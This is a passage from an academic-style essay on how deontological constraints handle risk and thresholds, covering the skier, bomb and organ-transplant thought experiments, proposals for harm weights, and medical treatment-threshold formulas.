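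Suppose that only violations of a constraint are infinitely bad. As Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, an act with a tiny chance of being a violation then has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as a certain violation. If every option carries some such chance, they all have this expected value, and the decision-maker has no basis for choosing.

A better model of absolutism is lexical priority. One consideration has lexical priority over another if no quantity of the second can outweigh the first. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives an example from outside debates about killing, Cardinal Newman's belief that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. The ranking works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. A decision-maker could compare options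 by their probability of violating the constraint, and consider the benefits only to break a tie. This distinguishes a 1% risk from a certainty. But exact ties are rare, so the probability of violation would decide almost every choice, even if the options differed by only one in a billion.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argued in a 2022 blog post that a very large finite weight doesn't work well either. If it would be wrong to violate some constraint even to save a million lives, the weight must make a violation worse than a million deaths. Suppose an act would save ten thousand lives, but a few morally sensitive people think it violates the constraint, and you put the chance that they are right at 1%. One per cent of more than a million deaths is more than ten thousand, so by this weighting you should let the ten thousand die. Pruss can understand a person of principle refusing to do something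 clearly forbidden, but he finds it very implausible to refuse because of a 1% chance.

Pruss adds a case that does not depend on multiplying probabilities by values. A bomb has a 1% chance of working, in which case it will kill a million people. Disarming it carries an independent 1% chance of violating a constraint. Pruss thinks you should disarm it. But anyone who thinks a violation is worse than a million deaths has reason to prefer a 1% chance of the deaths to a 1% chance of the violation, whatever their attitude to risk.

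### Two skiers

Huemer sets out three options for an absolutist who is unsure whether an act is of a forbidden kind. The first is to forbid the act if there is any chance that it is of that kind, which rules out nearly everything. For example, if breaking promises is always wrong, this would forbid almost any act, because any act might break a forgotten promise. The second is to forbid the act only if it is certain to be of that kind, which rules out almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain. The third is to set a probability threshold above which the prohibition is absolute and below which good enough consequences can justify the act. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the general strategy of ignoring small enough probabilities "discounting" and lists many philosophers who discuss it as a way to make absolutism usable.

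Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, gave the best-known argument against a threshold. Two skiers on different paths down a mountain are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer with a rifle can stop a skier only by killing them. In this example, killing a murderer to save the victims is right, but killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden. The skiers may not know that they are about to set off avalanches.

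Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either skier, whether or not they shoot the other. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8%, so shooting both carries a 17.2% chance of killing someone innocent, which is above the threshold.

Some pairs of acts are wrong only in combination. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off. In that case, cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do, whereas shooting the first skier has no effect on whether the second is innocent.

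The rescuer could keep a running total, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer objects that this would shut down the criminal courts. If a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is 0.01%, a thousandth of the threshold, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person exceeds 10% after 1,054 convictions. If jurors kept personal totals instead, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. A jury whose members had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt when another jury needed only 95%.

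Tarsney instead judges each choice separately. The rescuer may then shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, because there are still two choices to make. But if the rescuer can only kill both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, with a risk of 17.2%, and the rescuer must let twenty people die. Whether the rescuer may fire a bullet that kills both skiers therefore depends on whether they could have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is extremely counterintuitive.

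### One person at a time

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that constraints protect individuals, in an argument Tenenbaum (2017) explains in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. Each skier has a claim against the rescuer, but the two together are not a further person with a claim. The threshold should therefore apply to each person's risk separately, and since each skier has only a 9% chance of being innocent, the rescuer may shoot both. Similarly, a court may convict if each defendant is very probably guilty, even though over the years it will punish some innocent people.

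This reply deals well with the skiers and the court, and it fits the idea that people are not resources to add up. But it doesn't help when several risks fall on the same person. Suppose someone fires six revolvers at Mary, each with one bullet in its six chambers. Each shot has a 1/6 chance of killing her, but together they have a 66.5% chance. Each shot would fall below a threshold of 20%, even though the series would far exceed it.

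Huemer's main objection is about risks spread over many people. In his example, Joe, a soldier in a just war, has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more people than it killed. Killing enemy soldiers is permissible, but killing non-combatants violates their rights.

| Joe's option | Highest risk of wrongful death for any one person | Expected non-combatant deaths |
|---|---|---|
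| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are all non-combatants with probability 10% and otherwise all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the rule is that nobody may face a risk above 10%, only the first option is absolutely wrong. If Joe can't bomb the building, he has to destroy a city to avoid shooting one man who is probably a soldier.

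In a similar example from Tenenbaum, driving your car to buy running shoes will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world, and each person's risk is one in seven billion. Defenders of individual thresholds can answer that new shoes don't justify a death, even when only consequences count. But suppose you are driving to save two people. The consequences are then good enough, and nobody's risk comes near the threshold, so on their view you may kill a random stranger to save two others, which an absolute prohibition on killing should rule out.

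### Intention and knowledge

Other absolutists apply constraints to what a person intends. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians are inside, but can know that killing them is not part of the plan. If people are certain of their own intentions, they can avoid every risk of violating the constraint and still act.

Jackson and Smith object that people can be wrong about their intentions. Tenenbaum answers that only what a person did intentionally counts, whatever they believe about it. That seems right, but it doesn't help with the skiers, because the rescuer certainly intends to kill them and the doubt is about whether they are innocent.

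An absolutist could say that the rescuer doesn't intend to kill anyone *innocent*. But a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender could say the same, since the plan would work just as well if everyone in the city were a soldier. Huemer points out that any reasonable version of double effect has to condemn this pilot. The doctrine must therefore cover people whom the pilot has good reason to think innocent, and we then need to know how probable their innocence must be.

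A constraint on intentions is not enough to guide medical decisions. No doctor intends the deaths that treatment 2 causes, so the constraint would not apply even if the drug killed 40% of patients. Doctors would still need some way to weigh side effects against benefits.

Tenenbaum's own proposal replaces probability with knowledge, so there are no probabilities to add up. Constraints apply to kinds of intentional act, and what people know helps determine which acts they can perform. Shooting someone you know to be a murderer is a different act from shooting someone who may be one. If the rescuer knows that both skiers are murderers, shooting both is permissible. The absolute prohibition applies to shooting any skier the rescuer does not know to be a murderer.

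Risky acts have their own rules. One rule might be never to kill, another to endanger a life only for a very significant good, and a third to impose trivial risks only for at least some small good. Tenenbaum denies that endangering someone simply means exceeding some probability of death. We can see that taking a child white-water rafting is acceptable, but holding a baby out of a high window for fresh air is not, without knowing which is riskier.

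The proposal has difficulty when the stakes change. Tenenbaum imagines a llama owner who charges children to pet the animal, knowing that it does not spit. The owner then learns that llama saliva would leave the next child in agony for life. It now seems wrong to let that child pet the llama, although the evidence that it won't spit has not changed. Tenenbaum suggests that the owner may no longer *know* that it won't spit. If so, knowledge requires stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse, which is much like a probability threshold that varies with the harm.

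The problem of repeated risks also returns. Suppose a soldier fires at 1,000 people, each with a 99.9% chance of being an enemy combatant, and that this is enough for knowledge in each case. The chance that at least one is innocent is 63%, so the soldier doesn't know that they are all combatants. Each shot is permissible, but going to war seems impermissible. Tenenbaum replies that committing oneself to a series of acts can be a different act from any of its parts, and may be wrong even if each part is permissible. This is plausible for declaring war or setting up a court system. But the reply amounts to accepting Jackson and Smith's result, and it still requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough for knowledge.

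### Choosing a probability

Tarsney tries to derive the threshold. In the example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. Keeping a promise is assumed to be infinitely good and breaking one infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. If the probability of a promise is p, painting is worth at least 20 with probability p, and the game with probability 1 − p. Painting can therefore dominate only if p is at least 1/2. When it is, painting is also at least as likely to reach every other level, and more likely to reach levels above 20, so it dominates the game.

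The argument avoids the trouble with infinite expected values because it only compares probabilities. But a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and Tarsney grants that other principles may require more caution. The result also depends on treating compliance as infinitely good, which is odd for a prohibition on killing, since most people comply with it all day without effort. If sparing an innocent skier is merely acceptable, shooting has some chance of a better result unless the skier is certainly innocent, so dominance rules out shooting only in that case.

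Tarsney's second argument connects the threshold to a ratio. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then a thousand people may each do this for different groups, and one person may do it a thousand times. It is hard to see why it would be wrong for that person to do it all at once by pressing a single button. The button has a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person, and on average it kills ten and saves 10,000. If pressing it is permissible, pressing it should also be permissible when the button is certain to kill exactly ten people, even if we know their names, a conclusion absolutists cannot accept.

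Tarsney thinks they should resist the step from a thousand separate choices to one. This might help a person who makes the choices one by one, but not a regulator who approves a drug for thousands of patients in a single choice.

The ratio stays the same throughout this argument. Taking a 1% risk of one death to save ten people exchanges 0.01 expected deaths for ten lives, a ratio of 1 to 1,000. Anyone who accepts this exchange implicitly gives a caused death at most 1,000 times the weight of a prevented one, for risks of that size. Absolutists don't need a ratio for risks above their probability threshold, but they have to choose that threshold, and below it they need a ratio like everyone else.

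Huemer would drop the threshold and give a violation that is certain to occur a finite weight W, so that a violation with probability p has weight p × W. This replaces the two numbers with one but brings back Pruss's problem, since anyone who sets W above a million deaths must let ten thousand people die rather than take a 1% risk of a violation.

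## Threshold deontology: a constraint that gives way at a limit

Threshold deontology, which many philosophers call moderate deontology, holds that the constraint against killing applies even when breaking it would save more lives than it would take, and gives way only when enough lives are at stake. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson, 2019) introduces the view with two cases. Leona is a surgeon with five patients who will each die without a transplant, and a healthy patient who has come in for a check-up could supply all the organs. Janik has discovered nuclear devices that are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Disarming them requires a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik removes it. On this view, Leona must not kill the patient, but Janik may kill the bystander.

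Leona's case requires a harm weight of at least 5, because a lower weight would let her kill one person to save five. Janik's case requires a weight below the number of people on that stretch of coast, which is many millions. Supporters of the view agree about pairs of cases like these, but they have said much less about where the limit lies between them.

### Who defends the view, and with what numbers

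In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal. He left open whether these limits still hold when respecting them would lead to a moral catastrophe, and he did not say how many deaths would count as one. Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992) quotes a later remark in which Nozick says he "did not imagine the transition as smooth" and compares it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change.

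Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it, permissibly or not, from violating a right, which is infringing it impermissibly. Absolutists think that every infringement is a violation, while threshold deontologists think that some infringements are permissible. Shelly Kagan, a critic of constraints, counts people who accept constraints as deontologists even if they think enough good can override those constraints. Samantha Brennan argued in 1995 that more must be at stake to justify killing someone than to justify punching them in the nose. None of the three defends a particular number of lives as the threshold.

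Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about a commission that had largely defended the interrogation methods of Israel's General Security Service. Moore thinks that torturing an innocent person could be right if the alternative were terrible enough, but that almost no decision an interrogator really faces, and perhaps none, comes close. He likens the constraint to a dam that holds back all the water until it rises over the top, but he doesn't say how much harm it takes to reach that point.

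Thomas Nagel comes closest to giving a figure. He would allow someone to kill an innocent person on purpose only if nothing else could avert a very great evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, reads this as a ratio of about 50 to 1, which corresponds to w = 50. But Nagel's "say" suggests he picked the number as an example.

Cook argues that the limit must be high. Saul Smilansky objected that someone who lets consequences override constraints is a pluralist, not a deontologist. Cook answers that such a person is still a deontologist as long as constraints weigh far more than consequences, and concedes that ratios such as 70 to 30 or 80 to 20 might not be enough. These ratios correspond to harm weights of about 2.3 and 4. By this standard, the medical weight of 3 that Dawid and Senn criticise might be too low to count as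 deontology, but a weight of 50 would be high enough.

Other numbers in the literature are illustrations. Ellis supposes that murdering one person is wrong if it saves one and right if it saves 400. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, Moore and Larry Alexander, a leading critic of the view, imagine a threshold for torture somewhere between two lives and a thousand. In another version of the bomb case, Johnson supposes that Janik must kill one person to save 10,001.

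### A fixed amount, a ratio or a sliding scale

A definite threshold for killing one person would not settle the threshold for killing several. Suppose Nagel is right that saving 50 people justifies killing one. Killing ten might then require saving 500, or it might require far more. It might also require only the same surplus of 49 lives, so that saving 59 people would be enough.

Let B be the expected benefit of an act and H its expected harm, both measured in lives. Threshold deontologists require the net benefit, B − H, to reach some amount, and that amount can depend on the harm in several ways.

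| Form of the limit | The act is permissible only if | Net benefit required |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | B − H > N | N, however much harm the act does |
| Ratio | B > w × H | λ × H, in proportion to the harm |
| Sliding scale | B > w(s) × H | (w(s) − 1) × H, where s is how badly the act harms each victim |

A constant harm weight is the ratio form, because B > w × H is the same condition as B − H > λ × H. It can disagree completely with a fixed amount. Compare a weight of 100 with a fixed threshold of 1,000 net lives:

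| Act | w = 100 | 1,000 net lives |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 101 | Allowed, since 101 is more than 100 × 1 | Forbidden, since the net gain is 100 |
| Kill 1,000 to save 2,001 | Forbidden, since 2,001 is less than 100 × 1,000 | Allowed, since the net gain is 1,001 |

The two rules are equally strict when λ × H = N, which happens here at about 10.1 victims (1,000/99). The fixed threshold is stricter when there are fewer victims, and the ratio is stricter when there are more.

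A fixed threshold also implies a weight on harm of 1 + N/H, which shrinks as the number of victims, H, grows. If the threshold, N, is 1,000 net lives, the weight is 1,001 for one victim, 101 for ten, 2 for a thousand and 1.001 for a million. For killing on a large enough scale, the view is therefore almost the same as ordinary consequentialism. This is hard to accept if the constraint exists to protect each victim, since the millionth victim has as strong a claim as the first.

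A fixed threshold can also give different answers depending on how acts are divided up. With a threshold of 1,000 net lives, killing one person to save 101 falls well short, and so does doing the same to different people the next day. But a single decision to do it eleven times kills 11 people and saves 1,111, and the net gain of 1,100 exceeds the threshold. A ratio gives the same answer for the single act and the series. This matters to a hospital or a regulator, whose policies consist of many similar decisions about individual patients.

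A fixed threshold is useless to a doctor with one patient. No treatment can gain that patient more than one life, so a threshold of even one net life would forbid every treatment with any risk of death. Deontologists can reasonably reply that they meant the threshold only for intentional killing, but that leaves doctors without guidance about side effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further question of how to reason once the stakes have passed the limit. Suppose killing one person would save 2,000, and killing a second would save two more. Both plans exceed a fixed threshold of 1,000 net lives. If only consequences count beyond the threshold, the decision-maker should kill both people, since that saves a net 2,000 lives instead of 1,999. With w = 100, the second killing adds 2 to the benefit and 100 to the weighted harm, so the decision-maker kills only one. That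 is closer to what most deontologists want, because the second victim would die to save only two others.

On a sliding scale, the limit rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, it takes more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. A constant weight already produces a simple sliding scale, because it multiplies the size of the harm. If a broken nose is a thousandth as bad as a death and w = 100, the benefit must be worth more than a tenth of a life to justify breaking a nose and more than a hundred lives to justify a killing.

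With the same weight, however, someone may break one nose to prevent 101 broken noses but not 99. Many people would set a much lower threshold for noses and still require a killing to save a hundred lives. They need a weight that increases with the severity of the harm.

The encyclopedia also mentions that sliding-scale versions may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does, an idea it traces to Amartya Sen. Harm-penalised utility is a theory of this kind. Critics take the equivalence as a sign that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism, but whether the theory is called deontological or consequentialist matters little for choosing a weight. A decision-maker with w = 100 still refuses to kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two, the verdict that most clearly separates deontologists from their opponents.

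### Threshold functions

Two legal scholars, Zamir and Medina, have made the most systematic attempt to give the limit a mathematical form. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), they want to add constraints to cost-benefit analysis, the economist's method of comparing a policy's total benefits with its total costs. They think moderate deontology fits both common moral judgement and legal doctrine but has lacked precision. They therefore propose a threshold function, which determines whether an act or a rule may infringe a constraint.

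A threshold function compares an act's net benefit with a threshold. The act is permissible only if B − H > T, where B is the benefit, H is the harm and T is the threshold, which may be a constant, a multiple of the harm or something more complicated. To construct such a function, a lawmaker has to decide which benefits and harms count and choose the threshold's size and form. These choices can differ from one area of law to another. For anti-terrorist measures, Zamir and Medina discuss how the threshold should depend on the probability of an attack and on the attacker's culpability. For free speech, they consider different thresholds for different categories of speech.

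Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that mathematical functions are the right way to think about the limits of a constraint. He suggests that threshold functions may fail to capture discontinuities in our moral judgements and the experience of following a rule. His most concrete objection is to linear functions. We might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if this would save 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A linear function would then forbid dropping an atomic bomb that killed ten million people and saved the entire human race of seven billion, because that ratio is only 700 to 1.

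Almost any weight on caused harm allows the bomb in the example as stated. The whole human race will otherwise die, so the bomb leaves the ten million worse off than the default only by taking whatever time they had left. To test the ratio, suppose instead that the ten million are safe unless the bomb falls on them, and that it would save the other 6.99 billion. The ratio is then 699 to 1, and w = 1,000 forbids the bomb.

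This counts against a single ratio, but a straight line can still fit both judgements if it doesn't start at zero. Suppose the required net benefit is 8,990 lives plus 100 for each person killed. Killing ten people then requires a net benefit of more than 9,990, which means saving more than 10,000. Killing ten million requires a net benefit of just over a billion, and the bomb provides 6.98 billion. Lines with any slope from 0 to about 698 would also fit, so two judgements about extreme cases can rule out a shape but barely constrain the numbers.

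A combination of this kind still has some of the problems of a fixed amount, because its starting sum of 8,990 lives would rule out every risky treatment for a single patient. A lawmaker could use it for bombing and a plain ratio for medicine, but would then need a reason to treat the two differently.

Wonnell also worries about political abuse, because officials have so much freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when it gives way. Zamir and Medina say the central constraint is against harming people. Yet when someone damages another's reputation, it is unclear whether the constraint applies to the speaker, who harms the victim, or to a government that wants to silence the speaker. Changing the answer reverses the burden of proof, much as changing the default action reverses what counts as harm.

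Publishing a threshold function in advance would limit this freedom somewhat, since an official who had committed to a weight of 100 could not quietly use 10. But the official could still redescribe which act needs the justification, so a government that adopts a harm weight should also publish its default.

### What may count towards the limit

The formula for expected benefit adds up gains across people, however small each gain is. If a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, then w = 100 allows someone to kill a person to prevent a little over 100 million headaches. Brennan's theory of thresholds avoids this result. According to Cook, it has three parts:

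- There is a total amount that must be at stake before anyone may infringe a given right.
- Each beneficiary must have some minimum at stake, or their gain doesn't count towards the total.
- At least one beneficiary must have as much at stake as the person whose right the act infringes.

Under the minimum, headaches never count in favour of killing. Cook objects that if a murder would prevent a hundred other murders and a million headaches, the headaches are one more reason in its favour, though a weak one. This example is a weak objection to Brennan's rule, because the hundred murders already exceed a threshold of fifty. A better test would be a murder that prevented 49 others and a million headaches. Anyone who doubts that the headaches could make up for the one missing life has some sympathy with her rule.

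Cook's objection to the requirement about the worst-off beneficiary is stronger. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless you remove one person's arm. No beneficiary has as much at stake as the victim, so Brennan forbids removing the arm. Now add one person who will otherwise lose an arm. The requirement is met, and if a thumb is above the minimum, all million thumbs count. It is odd that the claims of a million people should count only if one more person stands to lose an arm.

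A constant weight has no such jump. If losing a thumb is a tenth as bad as losing an arm, w = 100 allows removing an arm once that saves more than 1,000 thumbs. But it also means that preventing enough headaches can justify causing a death. Someone who finds this unacceptable could keep the weight and add Brennan's minimum, but would then have to defend both.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Neither a shape nor a rule about headaches explains why the limit lies where it does. Cook quotes Alexander, who asks whether a killing must save 2, 20, 200 or 2,000 lives to meet the threshold, and why. Alexander argues that thresholds are foreign to deontology and that its defenders add them only to escape counterexamples.

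Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, argues against Moore's version. One of his arguments concerns cases just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are about to die. A decision-maker may not kill an innocent person to save them, but could pull one more person into danger, and the killing would then be permissible because it would save 1,000. The extra person ends up as safe as before, so the only people who benefit from the killing are the same 999 whose lives were not enough to justify it.

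The trick depends on resetting the default halfway through. Compared with doing nothing from the start, the whole plan saves 999 people and kills one, so it falls short of the threshold. A decision-maker who judges plans as a whole therefore has no reason to put anybody in danger. But this answer doesn't cover the case of a stranger who arrives after the thousandth person has wandered into danger by accident. The stranger may kill, even though a minute earlier they would have had to let 999 people die.

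Ellis generalises the objection. Terrorists will kill some hostages unless you murder an innocent person. Call murdering one person to save one Act 1, murdering one to save two Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. If Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, threshold deontologists seem to be committed to four claims:

- At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong and becomes right.
- There is no non-arbitrary way to specify this number.
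- The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The four claims can't all be true. Ellis thinks the second is true because the two considerations have no common measure. A deontologist holds that murder is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, whereas the case for saving the hostages is entirely about results. Speed limits are different, because the limit is there to protect life and so is the exception for someone driving a heart patient to hospital. People who disagree about the exception at least know what kind of evidence would be relevant.

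Some deontologists appeal to the judgement of a wise person. Ellis dismisses this as little more than bluff, because judgement must be based on something and nobody has said what. Others might hold that there is a correct number but we don't know it. Ellis compares this with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at a precise but unknown moment. He thinks that belief is false but intelligible, because there could be facts about personhood we don't yet understand. It is much harder to imagine a discovery that would show that murdering one person is permissible to save 27 people but not to save 26.

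The axioms that Koch and colleagues use don't resolve Ellis's objection. Consistent preferences imply a definite weight, but they don't justify that weight over any other.

His argument is also stronger against some weights than others. A weight of 1 has an obvious rationale, that every death matters equally, and an infinite weight reflects the view that some acts are never permissible. Only the weights in between seem to need a special explanation.

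### Vagueness and small differences

The most popular reply is that there is no sharp line between right and wrong. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men are clearly bald. Likewise, Act 1 may be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with no first permissible act in between. Ellis grants this for the sake of argument. He notes that some cases fall between saving 56 people and saving 57, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel.

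But he denies that it solves the problem. Nobody can say exactly where red turns into orange, but people's shared use of the words determines where the blurred region lies in the spectrum. A deontologist who says that murder becomes permissible when it saves somewhere between 50 and 60 lives still has to explain why the range isn't between 7 and 20, which takes as much justification as defending a precise number.

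Ellis is right that vagueness helps with Alexander's complaint that a single extra life should not make all the difference. A constant weight also helps, because it makes the difference at the limit small. At w = 100, killing one person to save 99 is worse than doing nothing by the equivalent of one life, and killing one to save 101 is better by the same amount. The extra lives change the verdict just as a slightly lower price turns a bad purchase into a good one. The switch is dramatic only if the constraint is absolute up to the limit and then disappears.

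Ellis's solution is to model morality on law. A legislature that had to say when killing hostages' neighbours was permissible would first use the law's purpose to find a reasonable range, and then choose an arbitrary point within it. The choice would do no harm, because the law's purpose would not determine a more exact point.

This could work for a harm weight, but only by changing the justification for the weight. If the rule's purpose is to save lives, the weight starts at w = 1, and only practical considerations can raise it, such as the danger that people will create emergencies as an excuse to kill. The deontologist's original reason for a higher weight, that killing is intrinsically wrong, would no longer apply.

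### Stringency

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that Alexander's objection starts in the wrong place. He argues that we should first ask why a constraint holds in everyday cases, and then why it gives way when the stakes are enormous. His answer to both questions is that the more stringent obligation prevails. Leona's duty not to kill is more stringent than her duty to save five people, and Janik's duty to save millions is more stringent than his duty not to kill. The threshold is the point at which one obligation becomes more stringent than the other. Because the same principle applies on both sides of that point, the threshold is not a foreign addition to the theory.

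This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc, and it suits a harm weight well, which also applies the same rule below and above the limit. But the size of the threshold now depends on how we measure stringency, and Moore acknowledges that the measure must not beg the question. If the stringency of the duty not to kill just means the number of lives needed to override it, we have to know the threshold before we can measure the stringency.

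Punishment might offer an independent way to rank constraints, since the law punishes murder more severely than theft. The ranking would help to decide which constraints should have higher limits. It would not show how many lives saved are equivalent to a murder, because prison sentences don't measure the value of rescuing people.

### Averaging people's judgements

Cook agrees with Ellis that constraints and consequences have no common measure, and proposes to find the limit by asking people. He first replaces the single threshold with a range. Killing is forbidden below the range, optional within it, and required above it. In his example, the range is 50 to 100 lives saved by one murder, which means that any harm weight w from about 50 to 100 would be acceptable.

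The range begins where people's intuitions about a case become unclear, on average, and ends where they become clear again. Cook thinks this is not arbitrary because threshold deontology is supposed to describe common-sense morality, and people's considered judgements make up that morality.

Ellis had already argued that a group's agreement can't settle what is right, because a person must be able to criticise the morality of their own group. If everyone picked 50 as the threshold and nobody could say why, he writes, that would be a bizarre mystery, and we would learn nothing about moral theory from it. Cook accepts the consequence that Ellis wanted to avoid. He thinks thresholds may differ between cultures and doubts that any culture's threshold is closer to the truth than another's.

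This method is hard to reconcile with Cook's claim that a deontologist's threshold must be high. If the average answer in some culture were three lives, his method would make three the correct threshold there, but by his definition the resulting theory might not be deontology. Cook expects people everywhere to give constraints much more weight than consequences, but admits he has no evidence for this.

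Even with perfect survey data, taking an average requires choosing between the mean and the median. Suppose nine of ten people say that saving 50 lives justifies a killing, and the tenth says a million. The mean is 100,045 and the median is 50. If the tenth person is an absolutist who rejects every number, there is no finite mean. The median seems better because it doesn't let one person dictate the answer, but this is a judgement about fairness that can't be drawn from the survey.

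### Why a deontologist would accept a limit

Even a fair average would not explain why people who believe in constraints should want them to have limits. Johnson tries to explain this from within deontology, starting from respect for the dignity of persons, which is also the usual argument for absolutism.

She sets aside the idea that dignity creates the constraint and human welfare limits it. She thinks that if the two simply compete, the theory comes close to ordinary consequentialist weighing, and it is unclear how the victim is still respected. Alexander similarly complains that people become expendable resources once the threshold is reached.

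Johnson's alternative relies on dignity alone. Respecting people means not doing certain things to them, but it also means acknowledging them when our actions will affect them. The 10,001 people whom the bomb will kill have dignity too. Johnson finds it insincere for an absolutist to claim to take them into account, however terrible the absolutist feels about their deaths, because no number of them could change the absolutist's decision. To truly acknowledge people, we must let their fate change what we do in at least some situation.

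An absolutist can reply that the 10,001 would make a difference in many situations, such as one where Janik could disarm the bomb without killing anyone. Johnson needs the stronger claim that they must be able to make a difference even against a constraint, which the absolutist denies. Her argument is therefore more likely to reassure people who already accept thresholds than to convert those who don't. It does show that someone can accept a limit without giving up the idea of dignity.

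Johnson holds that the constraint against harming the victim still applies after the threshold. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by donating a million dollars. Claudia may act with pride and without hesitation. If Janik killed the bystander in that spirit, we would think something was wrong with him. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt, anguish and pride at having done something terrible but necessary. A harm weight captures part of this, since the bystander's death still counts heavily against the act even when the benefit is larger. It doesn't capture the remorse, which concerns how Janik should feel, not what he should choose.

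Johnson's theory also restricts which benefits count. Plants and works of art have no dignity, so she suggests it might be wrong to break someone's little finger to save an entire species of tree, unless losing the species would harm people or animals. Because animals are sentient, they can count, though perhaps differently from people.

Johnson uses the distinction between doing and allowing harm to explain why five lives are not enough. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, we may do harm only to prevent a great deal of it. The distinction therefore supports a weight above 1, and the duty to acknowledge everyone affected supports a finite one. Any weight from just above 1 to several billion would satisfy both. Johnson doubts that a foundational theory will ever narrow this range, and leaves where the limit lies to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements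 about particular cases until they fit together.

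## Ratios of benefit to harm in medicine

Doctors have to compare benefits with harms every day, and since the 1970s medical researchers have offered them numerical formulas for doing so. Most of the numbers in these formulas measure how bad a side effect is compared with the disease, not how much worse it is to cause a harm than to allow an equal one.

### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published one of the first such formulas in 1975. Suppose a doctor isn't sure whether a patient has a disease and can't run any more tests. If the patient has it, treatment improves the outcome by an amount B. If not, treatment does only damage, of an amount H. (Here B and H are what is at stake for a patient whose condition is known, not averages over all patients.) If p is the probability of disease, treatment is better on average when

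p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H/(H + B).

In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues call the threshold model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but say that clinicians rarely use it at the bedside. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024), Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues attribute this to the need to estimate the benefit and harm of treatment first. They instead start from the probability of disease and calculate how large the ratio of benefit to harm would have to be to justify treatment.

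Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A routine test finds bacteria in her urine. She has no symptoms of an infection and about a 6% chance of developing them. The ratio is 0.94/0.06, or about 16, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat a patient who needs them is at least 16 times as bad as treating one who doesn't. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, so they would wait and see, in line with current recommendations. The doctor doesn't need to judge exactly how many times as bad it is, only whether the number is above or below 16, much as a doctor using λ* doesn't need to choose an exact λ.

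Pauker and Kassirer's *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) gives a later version for cases where the doctor can order a test that has its own risks. This version has two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

The formula contains no extra penalty for causing harm. To add one, we multiply H by the harm weight w, so the doctor treats only if p > wH/(wH + B). Suppose an untreated infection really is 16 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. The threshold is then 1/17, or 5.9%, at w = 1, and 3/19, or 15.8%, at w = 3. A doctor who uses w = 1 would give antibiotics to the woman with a 6% risk, but a doctor who uses w = 3 would not.

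### Severity and causation

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an example that helps separate the two kinds of weight. A drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a stroke or serious bleeding in 1% of those who take it. If the side effects are as bad as heart attacks, the drug is worth taking for anyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%.

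This calculation gives equal weight to a stroke the drug causes and a heart attack it prevents, so w = 1. A doctor with w = 3 would prescribe the drug only to patients with a risk above 30%. Another doctor might set the threshold at 20% because they think a stroke is twice as bad as a heart attack, regardless of who or what caused it.

Let s be the severity of a side effect relative to the event that the treatment prevents. A doctor who takes both severity and causation into account treats only if

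events prevented > w × s × side effects caused.

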